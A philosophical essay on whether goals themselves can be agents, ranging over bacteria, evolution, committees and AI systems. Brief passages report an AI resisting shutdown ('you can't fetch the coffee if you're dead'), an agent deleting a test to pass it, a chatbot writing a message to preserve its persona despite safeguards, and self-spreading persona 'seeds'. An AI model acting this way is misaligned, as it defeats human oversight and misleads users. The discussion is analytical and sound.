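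An unlimited goal is therefore no less of a goal. It is harder to pursue, because failure is discovered late or never, and nobody can confirm success if the goal covers all of the future. Some very broad goals, such as the goal that everything should go well, seem empty because it is unclear what "well" excludes. Limiting that goal to this afternoon would leave it just as unclear.

Requiring an agent's goal to have *some* limit would also conflict with a common way of ranking agents. Ngo lists sensitivity to distant and long-delayed effects as one of six traits of goal-directed agency, so on his list a wider scope makes a system more of an agent. If the requirement applies to the light cone instead of the goal's content, it excludes nothing, because every physical system is limited in what it can measure and affect.

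### Goals as models of the world

Ngo has since proposed that many goals are limited in a different way. *On Goal-Models* (2026) suggests thinking of a goal as the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how one wants the world to be. Ngo contrasts such *goal-models* with utility functions, which he calls "global but shallow". A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. A goal-model is "local but deep", meaning that it represents one part of the world in detail and may include little about the rest.

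One of Ngo's examples is the goal of creating a great cathedral. An architect has a sense of the ideal building and of how its parts fit together, but he may be unable to give a meaningful score to each cathedral that falls short. A utility function always implies an answer to whether a 60% chance of a cathedral with a poor nave is better than a 40% chance of one with a poor choir, but the architect may think the question is silly. Ngo suspects that unwillingness to compromise is part of what makes some architects great.

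The architect can instead keep moving towards the ideal from wherever he is. Ngo compares him to a rocket locked on to a target, which keeps checking whether it is on course rather than calculating how bad it would be to miss to the left or right. This is close to the feedback account, with a detailed model in place of a single number such as 20 °C. Ngo thinks this approach works best near the goal. The head of a company can use it to keep the company on a steady path, whereas a schoolchild who hopes to run a large company has to start by comparing plans. He adds that people may choose their plans by a further feedback process, in which they try to keep their lives consistent with an idea of themselves, such as "I'm a good person".

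A commenter on *On Goal-Models* gives an example of a system that aims at an outcome without scoring the alternatives. A *decision transformer* is a program trained to predict what happens in records of, for example, people playing a video game. If it is given the assumption that the player eventually wins, it can predict the player's next move, and following these predictions produces decent play. The program contains no utility function, and there may be no way to get the probability of a win from it. However, it can mistake coincidences for causes, and it does not reliably choose the action that makes winning most likely.

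Another commenter argues that a goal-model can survive discovering that one was wrong about the world. For example, people once blamed malaria on bad air. Suppose a doctor then had wanted to rid a town of bad air. If her goal was just a score for the air, learning that mosquitoes spread the disease would not have changed it, and she would have kept ventilating houses. But she could have stopped worrying about the air and started draining ponds if her goal was a model in which clean air mattered because it kept people healthy.

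Ngo calls the idea of goal-models inchoate and admits that he doesn't know exactly what a model of the world is. The idea also doesn't solve the problem of the rock by itself, because we could credit the rock with a very simple model in which it sits where it is. Goal-models must meet the same requirements as utility functions, but they give us a reason to think that a goal can be partly determinate. The architect's goal clearly rules out a barn, and it can guide him for years without ranking every pair of flawed cathedrals.

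### What "end malaria" leaves out

A separate argument against treating goals as agents concerns their content. The content of the goal "end malaria" is that nobody has malaria. It doesn't include how many people should hold the goal, or whether anyone should. So if the goal sought out people to hold it, it would be pursuing something beyond its own content.

These two contents are different, because each can come true without the other. If a mosquito-borne virus had wiped out the malaria parasite before anyone thought of fighting it, malaria would have ended without the goal ever having a carrier. The goal could instead gain a billion carriers who accomplished nothing, and malaria would continue. The two can also conflict, because people have much less reason to carry the goal once malaria is gone, although a few may need to watch for the disease to return. Something that wanted the goal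 to have as many carriers as possible might do better to keep some malaria going.

The obvious reply is that being carried may be a means to ending malaria. Shah mentions a well-known argument about why an AI system might prevent people from turning it off: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The system doesn't need a separate desire to survive. It only has to want the coffee and understand that it can't fetch any once it is off. Likewise, nobody will end malaria if nobody is trying to, so a goal of ending malaria might seek carriers without a second ultimate aim.

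This reply can be tested, because people normally stop using a means when it stops being useful. Suppose a campaign can prevent 20 cases of malaria by spending £1,000 on bed nets. If it spends the £1,000 on recruitment instead, the new supporters give £1,500 for nets, which prevents 30 cases, so recruitment is the better way to fight malaria. Later, when most of the people who might join have joined, £1,000 of recruitment brings in only £600, which prevents 12 cases. If recruitment is just a means, the campaign should then go back to buying nets. It should also prefer one good parasitologist to a thousand people who will only wear a badge, and it should close down or shrink once malaria has ended.

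A campaign that did all this would be treating recruitment as a means, but, as with the preachers who moved indoors, this would not show that the goal was doing so. The campaign's director can work out when recruitment will pay for more nets. In the coffee example, the system stays on because it represents both the coffee and the switch, and it protects itself, the carrier of the goal. If another machine were already bringing the coffee, the system would not have this reason to stay on.

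If a campaign to end malaria kept recruiting when nets would do more good, having people carry the goal would look like an end in itself. But the director may want a larger staff, or the members may enjoy one another's company. Or perhaps nobody wants the recruiting, and campaigns that recruit a lot are just the ones that last. None of these explanations adds anything to the goal's content, "end malaria".

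The argument doesn't apply to goals that are about their own spread. A chain letter that tells each reader to send out ten copies has only one content, so it has no second content to conflict with. Some religious movements come close to this by making preaching a duty. In these cases, someone who denies that the goal is an agent has to rely on the earlier objection that the content itself doesn't act, since readers copy the letter and believers preach.

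## Organisms, evolution and groups

A chain letter spreads only because readers copy it, but a bacterium finds food using its own mechanisms. Biologists know a lot about how these mechanisms work, so bacteria are a good case for asking what has a goal, what the goal is, and what would show that we had ascribed the wrong one.

### How a bacterium finds food

The runs and random tumbles of *Escherichia coli* depend on receptors near its surface, which bind attractants such as the amino acid aspartate. Empty receptors keep an enzyme called CheA active. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors that turn the cell's flagella and reverses them, so the cell tumbles. When aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA slows down, less phosphate-carrying CheY reaches the motors, and the run lasts longer.

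Other enzymes then add methyl groups to the receptors, which gradually brings CheA back to its usual activity. In a steady concentration of aspartate, the cell soon tumbles as often as it would with none. The methyl groups reflect conditions a short time ago, the binding reflects conditions now, and the rate of tumbling depends on the difference. While the cell swims towards more aspartate, methylation lags behind binding and the run continues. The cell therefore drifts up the gradient without ever choosing a direction.

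On the awareness test, the bacterium registers its surroundings and keeps a brief record of them, which is more than a thermostat does. It also persists by correcting its course, since it will start to climb the gradient again if a current sweeps it away, but it makes no commitments.

People usually say that a bacterium's goal is to reach food. Julius Adler tested this in the 1960s and found that bacteria swam towards some chemicals they could not metabolise and ignored some that they could. The binding of chemicals to its receptors therefore steers the cell, and food helps to explain why bacteria have such receptors. "More food" and "more attractant" are both determinate contents, because the cell can end up with less of either, but only "more attractant" predicts where the cell will go when a chemical is food or an attractant but not both.

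Neither content has an obvious goal state. The feedback holds CheA's activity steady, so on a strict reading of Rosenblueth and colleagues, that activity would be the goal and the climb would be a side effect of the delay in restoring it. Finding food would then be a function of the behaviour, not a goal, by Castelfranchi's definition. The swimming cell is the best candidate for an agent here.

### How much better than chance

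Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose to measure how efficiently an organism solves a problem. They describe the problem by its possible states (including the goal states), the available moves, the constraints on them, a way of scoring results and how far ahead the system can look. Their measure is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_blind is the expected cost of reaching a goal state by random moves and τ_agent is the expected cost for the organism. A K of 0 means that the organism does no better than chance, and each additional unit means that it does ten times better.

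They measure cost by time in both of their examples. One is an amoeba, *Dictyostelium discoideum*, that crawls up a gradient of a chemical signal. They estimate that an amoeba wandering at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. A real one following the gradient takes about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times faster and gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for random movement halves the estimated wandering time and gives a K of 1.88 to 2.00, so the choice of formula doesn't change K much.

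Their other example is the planarian *Dugesia japonica* in water containing barium chloride, which destroys the heads of most worms within three days. By day 37, the worms have grown new heads that tolerate barium, and the activity of about 2,700 genes has changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed to find the right combination of ten of these genes, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, which gives a K of about 21.

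They call this estimate conservative because they leave out many genes and processes that would make the blind search longer. But the number ten is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If we keep all the other figures and change only this one, we get the following:

| Genes that must change together | Blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |

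The estimate also assumes that the blind search has only one solution to find. If a billion different combinations of ten genes would work, K falls from 21 to about 12. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random baseline, and consider it an advantage that researchers must state such assumptions to use the measure. That seems fair, but it means that the worm's K of 21 is not yet a measurement in the way that the amoeba's K of 2 is.

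In both cases, K also depends on what counts as a constraint. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl gets there much faster than one that moves at random. If gravity counts as part of how the marble "selects" its moves, K is high. If gravity counts as a constraint, which the random baseline must share, the marble has no alternative and K is 0. Anyone calculating K for an amoeba has to make the same decision about its receptors. A high K therefore doesn't show that a system compares options before acting, and Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves estimate that the amoeba looks ahead by only about a third of a second.

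K measures the organism, not its goal. The goal states are part of the problem's description. They are the same for the real amoeba and the one that wanders at random, which differ only in how they move.

### Does selection leave anything to explain?

Whatever its exact value, K does not show whether calling an organism an agent explains anything. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*) that it doesn't. They criticize the view that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. One of their main targets is Sultan (2021), which argues that selection on random mutations cannot by itself explain innovations such as the vertebrate eye. It proposes to supply the rest of the explanation by studying how organisms' capacities to respond shape their traits and what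 they pass on.

DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. Humans, and perhaps some other animals with complex nervous systems, represent goals and can invent new ones, such as the aim of a sport. In all other organisms, goal-directedness is adaptation. Selection explains why it exists and feedback mechanisms explain how it works, so agency adds nothing to the explanation.

DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that we can identify the goals. If a stem cell dies instead of developing into a specialised cell, was death its goal? Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. This looks self-destructive, but DiFrisco and Gawne say that only counting offspring can show whether it is adaptive. Similarly, saying that a wound heals because the animal has the goal of healing does not help us predict which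 wounds will fail to heal.

Defenders often reply that human agency must have evolved gradually from something simpler. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that flight also evolved gradually, but saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little would explain nothing. In Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco adds that extending a psychological concept to all of biology risks crediting every living thing with a hidden self-awareness.

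In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses them of a category error. He treats agency as a phenomenon, like photosynthesis, that has mechanisms and an evolutionary history. Selection can explain why foxes chase hares, but it does not predict whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, which depends on how hungry the fox is, whether it has cubs to look after and how likely it is to succeed. A theory of agency would explain how organisms combine such factors. Ball also points out that cells correct errors when they copy DNA, and argues that errors can exist only if goals do. In his view, "evolution introduces goals."

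Ball and his opponents agree on more than their tone suggests. DiFrisco and Gawne say that goal-directed behaviour needs an explanation, and Ball accepts that mechanisms and evolution provide it. He has a good case that "agency" can name the behaviour we are explaining. The word's psychological origin is a weak objection, since physicists took "work" from human labour without implying that machines labour as people do. But nobody has yet produced the theory of agency that Ball describes, so he has not shown that agency explains anything that mechanisms and evolution don't.

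Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, defend attributing agency because it is useful. They accept that a physical mechanism always exists, but argue that explaining a result afterwards is easier than knowing which experiment to try. In one of their examples, a 24-hour treatment leads an animal to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. They take how little the experimenter has to do as a sign that the tissue can manage the rest. However, a small input can also start a fixed programme, as when pressing one button starts a two-hour washing machine cycle. To tell whether the tissue is competent or following a fixed programme, we would have to put new obstacles in its way and see whether it still produced a leg.

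Levin and Resnik define an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and a goal as an outcome, event or situation that an agent promotes. Their definition is broad enough to include viruses, robots and corporations, but it distinguishes the agent from the goal. Even someone who accepts this whole defence would therefore need further support for Levin's suggestion that patterns are agents.

### The lawnmower and the gazelle

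Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets two requirements for a scientific account of agency. It must say where agency fits among the causes of what happens, and it must show that explanations cannot do without it. Desmond, in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, thinks the usual definition of agency as the capacity for goal-directed behaviour struggles to meet the second requirement because it cannot adequately distinguish agency from function. A robot lawnmower directs its behaviour towards a goal, but its designer settled in advance how it would respond. If natural selection has settled how an animal responds to each stimulus, we can explain its behaviour in the same way.

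Desmond writes this as B = f(Γ), where Γ stands for everything the organism senses and B for what it does. If selection has shaped f so that each kind of situation has a particular response, selection has "pre-decided" the behaviour. Agency requires a situation in which the behaviour has not been pre-decided. For example, a lion approaches a grazing gazelle. The gazelle has inherited tendencies to eat when hungry and to run from predators, and at some distance from the lion the two are about equally strong. Desmond argues that selection may have provided no instruction for this exact situation, so the gazelle itself has to decide what to do.

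A rock balanced on a cliff also falls one way or the other when the wind rises, but Desmond replies that Newton's laws have already settled what the rock will do. Desmond's account does not require the gazelle to be free of physical causes. One could say that Newton's laws have also settled what the gazelle's atoms will do, but Desmond is comparing two explanations of the gazelle's behaviour, one by selection and one by the gazelle's own weighing of its goals.

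A better objection is that selection could favour a rule for the trade-off, such as letting the lion come closer when food is scarce. If biologists found an inherited rule that predicted when gazelles would bolt, even in unfamiliar conditions, the gazelle would not be an agent in this case by Desmond's standard. But with or without such a rule, the gazelle weighs eating against fleeing. Neither goal could do this, because each is only one of the things being weighed.

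### Moving the parts around

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, ask which biological things are candidates for having goals. They imagine moving something to a random place in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there, it is a candidate. If it can do so only after being put back in a particular position in a larger system, any goal more plausibly belongs to that system.

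| Thing moved | What happens | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell generally does not copy it | No |
| Organ | It dies unless a surgeon reconnects it | No |
| Free-living cell | It survives and divides | Yes |
| Animal | It usually survives and can reproduce | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | It thrives, as beekeepers know | Yes |

Bourrat and Barron call their criterion crude, and it has awkward results. A mule would fail the criterion because it cannot reproduce, although it looks for food much as a horse does. Whether something meets the criterion also depends on which environment we choose.

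A mason's intention to build a tower fails the criterion for the same reason as the gene, because it works only in its place among the rest of his brain. The chain letter has a better case, because it resembles a *retrotransposon*, a stretch of DNA that cellular machinery can copy into new places in the genome. Some retrotransposons encode the proteins they need for this, while others rely on proteins that the first kind supply. Bourrat and Barron count even the dependent ones as candidates when those proteins are present. By the same reasoning, a chain letter is a candidate wherever there are willing readers. This is probably the best biological comparison for someone who thinks that ideas have goals of their own. But the criterion only identifies candidates and, by design, doesn't settle whether they have goals. A retrotransposon shows no sign of comparing places in the genome before it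 lands in one.

Things that fail the tests of agency can still be described in shorthand like Dawkins's. Saying "the heart is for pumping blood" is much quicker than writing a book about muscle and fluid flow, but Bourrat and Barron warn that such shorthand can mislead. Biologists once thought that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen, which obscured the fact that the workers collectively control her.

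### Natural selection as a supposed agent

Adaptations look purposeful because a trait's past effects help explain why it is common now. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, so animals today have hearts that pump well. "Hearts exist to pump blood" is a fair summary of this history, although it sounds like it describes a plan. Small improvements accumulate over many generations until the result looks designed.

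A population can register its environment in the weakest sense, because the climate affects which genes become common and those genes affect the next generation. Natural selection does not model future conditions. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew separate cultures of *E. coli* and exposed each to a virus that kills most of the bacteria. If the virus had caused the resistance, similar cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors. But in one set of 20 cultures, eleven had no resistant colonies and one had 107. The best explanation is that resistant mutants appeared by chance before exposure, and those that appeared early left many descendants.

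Natural selection does not persist in pursuing a goal either. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, Peter and Rosemary Grant observed that a drought in 1977 favoured finches with large beaks, while conditions after the heavy rains of 1983 favoured small ones, and nothing tried to preserve the earlier gain. Selection also fails Watson's (2023) requirement that an agent be able to forgo short-term gains for long-term ones, because, as Dawkins noted, replicators have no foresight.

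The result of the bounded-content test depends on which goal we ascribe to evolution. If the goal is for whatever reproduces best to become more common, almost nothing could count as failure, and the goal can be met even as a species dies out. The goal of improving the species does rule out some outcomes, but selection often works against it. In mice, a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype spreads because a male can pass it to over 90% of his offspring instead of the usual half. It spreads even though males with two copies are sterile or die as embryos.

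### Three canons and a tower

A honeybee colony may have a goal that no single bee has, and the same could be true of a committee. Suppose the three canons who run a cathedral must decide whether to add a tower. They agree to build it if and only if the piers can bear the weight (P) and the money will last (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canon B | Yes | No | No |
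| Canon C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each canon is consistent, but one majority accepts P, another accepts Q and a third rejects "P and Q". If each canon's answers to P and Q were like independent coin tosses, this would happen in 6 of 64 cases (about 9%). A committee that accepted all three results would be committed both to building the tower and to not building it.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure, majority or otherwise, can always give complete and consistent results on such questions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all voters alike and applies the same rule to every proposition, using only the votes on that proposition. The canons therefore have to give up at least one of these requirements. They could vote only on P and Q and derive the conclusion from the results, in which case they would build the tower although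 two of the three think they should not. They could also take trial votes, look for contradictions and discuss which answer to change.

List and Pettit think that a group which keeps its judgements consistent in some such way can be an agent in its own right. To predict whether the canons will build, we need to know what the committee has already accepted and how it handles contradictions, as well as how many canons favour the tower. The committee registers news through its members, can hold to a decision or reverse it, and has a goal that an unfinished tower would fail to meet. It would not be an agent if its members left the contradictions in the minutes unresolved. If Canon A made every decision and the others just signed, Canon A would be the agent rather than the committee.

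A market also combines many people's judgements, and can remove contradictions. Suppose people trade bets that pay £1 if they are right. A bet on P costs 70p, a bet on Q costs 70p, and a bet on "P and Q" costs 30p. A trader can buy "P and Q", "not P" and "not Q" for 30p each. At least one of these must pay out, so she spends 90p and gets back at least £1. Traders who notice this will keep buying until the prices change and the profit disappears.

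Correcting contradictions is therefore not enough for agency. The committee has a better claim to agency because its judgements will determine whether it builds, and contradictory judgements would get in the way. The traders only want to make money, and the market has no project of its own that depends on P and Q. It is also hard to say what would count as failure for a market. Every seller of grain may find a buyer while people who have no money starve, without the market having missed a target.

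### When the founding goal outlives the founders

All three canons may die before their successors finish the tower. The committee and its founding goal will then both have outlived the original members, so one might wonder which is the agent. Real organisations help answer this because a group can continue without its goal, or a goal without its group.

Franklin Roosevelt founded the organisation now known as the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. It could have closed after Jonas Salk's vaccine proved effective in 1955, but in 1958 it turned to birth defects, so the group survived a change in its main goal. The World Health Organization gave up its global campaign to eradicate malaria in 1969, but other organisations later took up the goal.

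The history of the March of Dimes is much easier to explain if the organisation was the agent. It learned through its staff that the polio vaccine had worked, considered what to do next and chose a new purpose. If the founding goal had been the agent, we would expect the organisation to have kept working on polio, which was still paralysing children in many countries.

A charitable trust whose founder has forbidden any change of purpose is a harder case. A century later, the trustees may not care about the purpose and still spend the money as the founder wished. The trust does less well on the will test than the March of Dimes, because it cannot give up its purpose. But this does not show that the founder's goal is acting. The trustees read the deed and obey it, partly because a court could make them. If the purpose becomes impossible, an English court can compare the alternatives and approve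 a similar one.

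## Artificial systems

Like a trust deed before trustees read it, an instruction to an AI system has no effect until a program processes it. When someone types "write a recipe for lentil soup for four" into a chatbot, the words encode the content of a goal, but nothing works towards a recipe until the program processes them. The way people have set up the program determines what it does next and how long it keeps going.

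### Where the goal is

Chatbots run on *language models*, programs that engineers train to predict text and then adjust to give useful answers. A model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, each based on the whole conversation so far. Its *weights* are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are temporary numbers that it computes as it reads and writes.

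When someone asks a model about soup, its weights are the same as they were before the request, so they can't hold this particular goal, although they make the model tend to do what people ask. The request steers nothing by itself. The best candidate for a goal state is therefore the request together with the activations it produces.

The model does reasonably well on the awareness test. If the user adds that she can't eat celery, the model changes the recipe, but it won't detect that she has burnt the lentils unless she says so. It does worse on the will test. It keeps to the soup recipe until it is finished, but abandons it at once if she asks for a limerick instead. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that most current systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals across interactions. The request passes the bounded-content test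 easily, since a cake recipe would not satisfy it.

An *agent system* puts a similar model in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. Suppose a shopkeeper asks such a system to fix her website's checkout page. It changes a line of code, runs a test, finds that the page still fails, and tries something else. Unlike the recipe writer, the system therefore registers the effects of its own actions and keeps adjusting its approach when an attempt fails.

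Here the goal state probably includes the task description, any notes the model has made for itself, and its activations. We could check this by changing "repair the checkout page" in the stored text to "make the test pass". If the system then deleted the test, the description must have been steering it. A system can also stray from its goal by accident, because agents are vulnerable to goal drift, distractions and an accumulation of errors, according to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*. By the lower grades, an agent system does have a will, but not a very dependable one.

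A *persona* is a character that a language model plays, with a name, a way of speaking and perhaps some stated wishes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations, revising it as they went. Between conversations, such a persona is stored as text on someone's computer.

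| Case | Best candidate for a goal state | Awareness | Will | Bounded content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering a prompt | The request and the activations it produces | Registers the conversation | Lasts for one answer | Usually |
| Agent system with a task | The task description, notes and activations | Also registers the effects of its actions | Corrects its course, but may drift | Depends on the task |
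| Copied persona | The persona text, once a model reads it | Only while a model plays it | The user carries it from one conversation to the next | Often vague |

In all three cases, the text that states the goal fails both the awareness test and the will test, and whatever passes them is a running system, sometimes with a person's help.

A stricter test of will would be whether a model can settle on an end that nobody gave it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let models choose their own goals in a controlled experiment and compared their choices with people's. The difference reported in the title matters when a model is meant to choose on a person's behalf. It matters less for agency, since a cat can be an agent even though its choices differ from a person's. It would be more informative to know whether a model keeps a goal it has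 chosen when another becomes slightly more attractive.

### Scoring behaviour

To say that an agent system is more goal-directed than a recipe writer, we need some way to measure goal-directedness. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's intentional stance. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, compares two predictions of the system's behaviour. One assumes that the system is pursuing a given goal with some degree of skill, and the other assumes that it acts at random:

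MEG = max E[ Σ ( log p(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here D is a decision, n is the number of options, and p is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to the option the system takes. The sum covers all decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. For each level of success, the goal-based prediction is the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so it requires no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and skill. "Max" means we use the level of skill that predicts best.

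MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. Suppose the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction also gives this a probability of 0.8, so its average logarithm is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random prediction gets log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. We can score other mice in the same way:

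| What the mouse does | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Runs towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always runs towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always runs left | 0 |
| Always runs away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always runs left is perfectly predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict it. The score also measures the strength of the evidence against randomness. For the mouse with a score of 0.19 per run, 20 runs would typically multiply the odds of the cheese-seeking description over a random one by about 47.

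The last mouse raises the problem of Cheever's reversed goals again, because avoiding cheese every time scores as high as getting it every time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving a negative score to any behaviour that does worse than chance. The highest possible score also grows with the number of decisions. A system that is only slightly goal-directed over a thousand steps can therefore outscore one that is perfectly goal-directed over two, so we should be careful when comparing scores from different tasks.

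The measure also gives a score of zero when a system's decisions have no effect on the goal. It can't score the cathedral goal itself as an agent, because the only decisions we could enter in the formula are the mason's or the bishop's.

### A language model in a maze

Behaviour alone can mislead about a system's goals, because a system may lack the ability to reach a goal it has, or succeed at a task because success serves some other goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined a model's activations as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a grid as text and asked it to move one step at a time to a goal square.

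The model made ten runs on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to dense mazes. The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

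In other grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It did so every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, something other than the goal in the prompt influenced its route.

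The researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate program that reads the model's activations and predicts what is on each square. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It was poor at finding walls, but its predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map decoded by the probe. Some failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

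That figure calls for some caution, because even a random move will sometimes be right on a mistaken map. The decoded map also explained the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did. Allowing the probe several guesses about each position made it more successful than the real grid, but extra guesses also make it easier for any move to count as right.

A bigger problem is that a probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers replaced activations with those from a run in which the goal or the model was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing a single layer at the points where the probe had read its map had no effect. The probe may therefore have found information that reflects where the goal and the model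 are but doesn't control the model's moves.

Even a map that controlled the model's moves would not be a goal state, because a system that wanted to avoid the goal square would also need to know where that square was. Plans are better evidence of a goal. Another probe predicted the model's next move with 66.5% accuracy just after the model had reasoned about it, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, accuracy for the next move was only 41.5%, but the probe predicted five moves in a row 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model seems to have encoded a rough plan and then concentrated on the next step. These results come from one model in a simple world that it could see in full. The researchers chose such a world partly because language models, including the most advanced ones, did badly when part of the grid was hidden.

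*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for something closer to a goal state in models that write computer programs, where a goal such as sorting a list breaks down into sub-goals such as merging two halves. It examines whether the activations represent the next sub-goal separately from the particular words the model is about to write. If researchers could find such a state, and replacing "merge the two halves" with a different sub-goal made the model write different code, it would be as reasonable to call that state a goal state as it is to call the bioelectric pattern in a two-headed worm one.

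### Whose goal is it?

Some philosophers would say that even a perfect measure of goal-directedness can't show whether the goal is the system's own. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely. Patrick Butlin has argued that such systems can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which also use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons. Leonard Dung prefers to describe agency along several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and long-term planning. On his approach, learning from reward can raise a system on some dimensions and leave it low on others.

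Learning from reward is relevant to agency because it shapes behaviour by its results. But many chatbots learned from reward during training, and their weights stay fixed when people use them. If agency required continued learning, they would have stopped being agents when training ended, even though they still behave in the ways they learned. A system's goal may also differ from the reward it was trained on. A program that earned rewards by fetching keys may go on fetching them when they are useless, much as a person may enjoy sugar when it does her no good.

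Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that AI systems can have a kind of agency but argues that it depends on human goals. Her example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. When the patient's messages are ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient to seek help. Nobody wrote a rule for those messages, so the program has some autonomy. But its caution makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa adds that any new goals an AI system sets itself will be sub-goals that serve the ones its designers gave it.

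This is a good account of responsibility. If the program gives harmful advice, we should ask about the people who designed it, approved it and recommended it to this patient. But the account is less good at identifying which goals a system has. A goal that a mason adopts on the bishop's orders is the mason's goal too. Training can also produce aims that serve nobody's purpose. The model that went after useless keys was not collecting them as a means of reaching the goal square, and probably nobody at OpenAI wanted it to collect them.

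Others require an agent's goals to come from how it maintains itself. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, describe a loop in which a system compresses the details of its own state into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain the details. For example, a rise in temperature leads *E. coli* to suppress genes for respiration in anticipation of a lack of oxygen. If conditions turn out differently, the mismatch can prompt a correction. Horibe and Suzuki find similar compression in artificial neural networks but place them lower on a spectrum of agency, because people assign the networks' objectives, whereas an organism's constraints come from its own regulation.

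A bacterium may not generate its goals in the required sense. Selection favoured ancestors that linked heat with a lack of oxygen, and the bacterium inherited the link. Horibe and Suzuki could reply that its survival now depends on how well it regulates itself, while a language model loses nothing by giving a bad answer. This difference in stakes is real, but it doesn't show that a system must have a stake in a goal to pursue it. An executor can pursue the goal of delivering the piano without having a stake in it.

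Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, go further, holding that only cells can have minimal agency. In their view, organisms make their own material, come from earlier organisms and can't be separated from what they are made of, whereas the same software can run on different hardware. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop agency of their own, and that what looks like a machine's agency belongs to the people who made it. They also ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded.

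The agent system that repairs the checkout page can partly check its own work, since it runs the test and responds to the result. But the shopkeeper can still find the page wrong when the test passes, and her judgement is the one that counts. If self-maintenance is necessary for agency, none of the three artificial cases qualifies. The requirement would also count against the view that goals are agents. Soto and Sonnenschein deny agency even to viruses because they depend on a host cell, and the goal of building a cathedral depends on much more outside help than a virus does.

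### Personas that spread

A group of chatbot personas that appeared in 2025 may be the closest thing to a goal that recruits its own carriers. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes people who came to believe that they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. The personas often talked about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Many of their users then posted manifestos on Reddit, along with "seeds", short texts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some also shared "spores", files describing a particular persona so that it could continue elsewhere.

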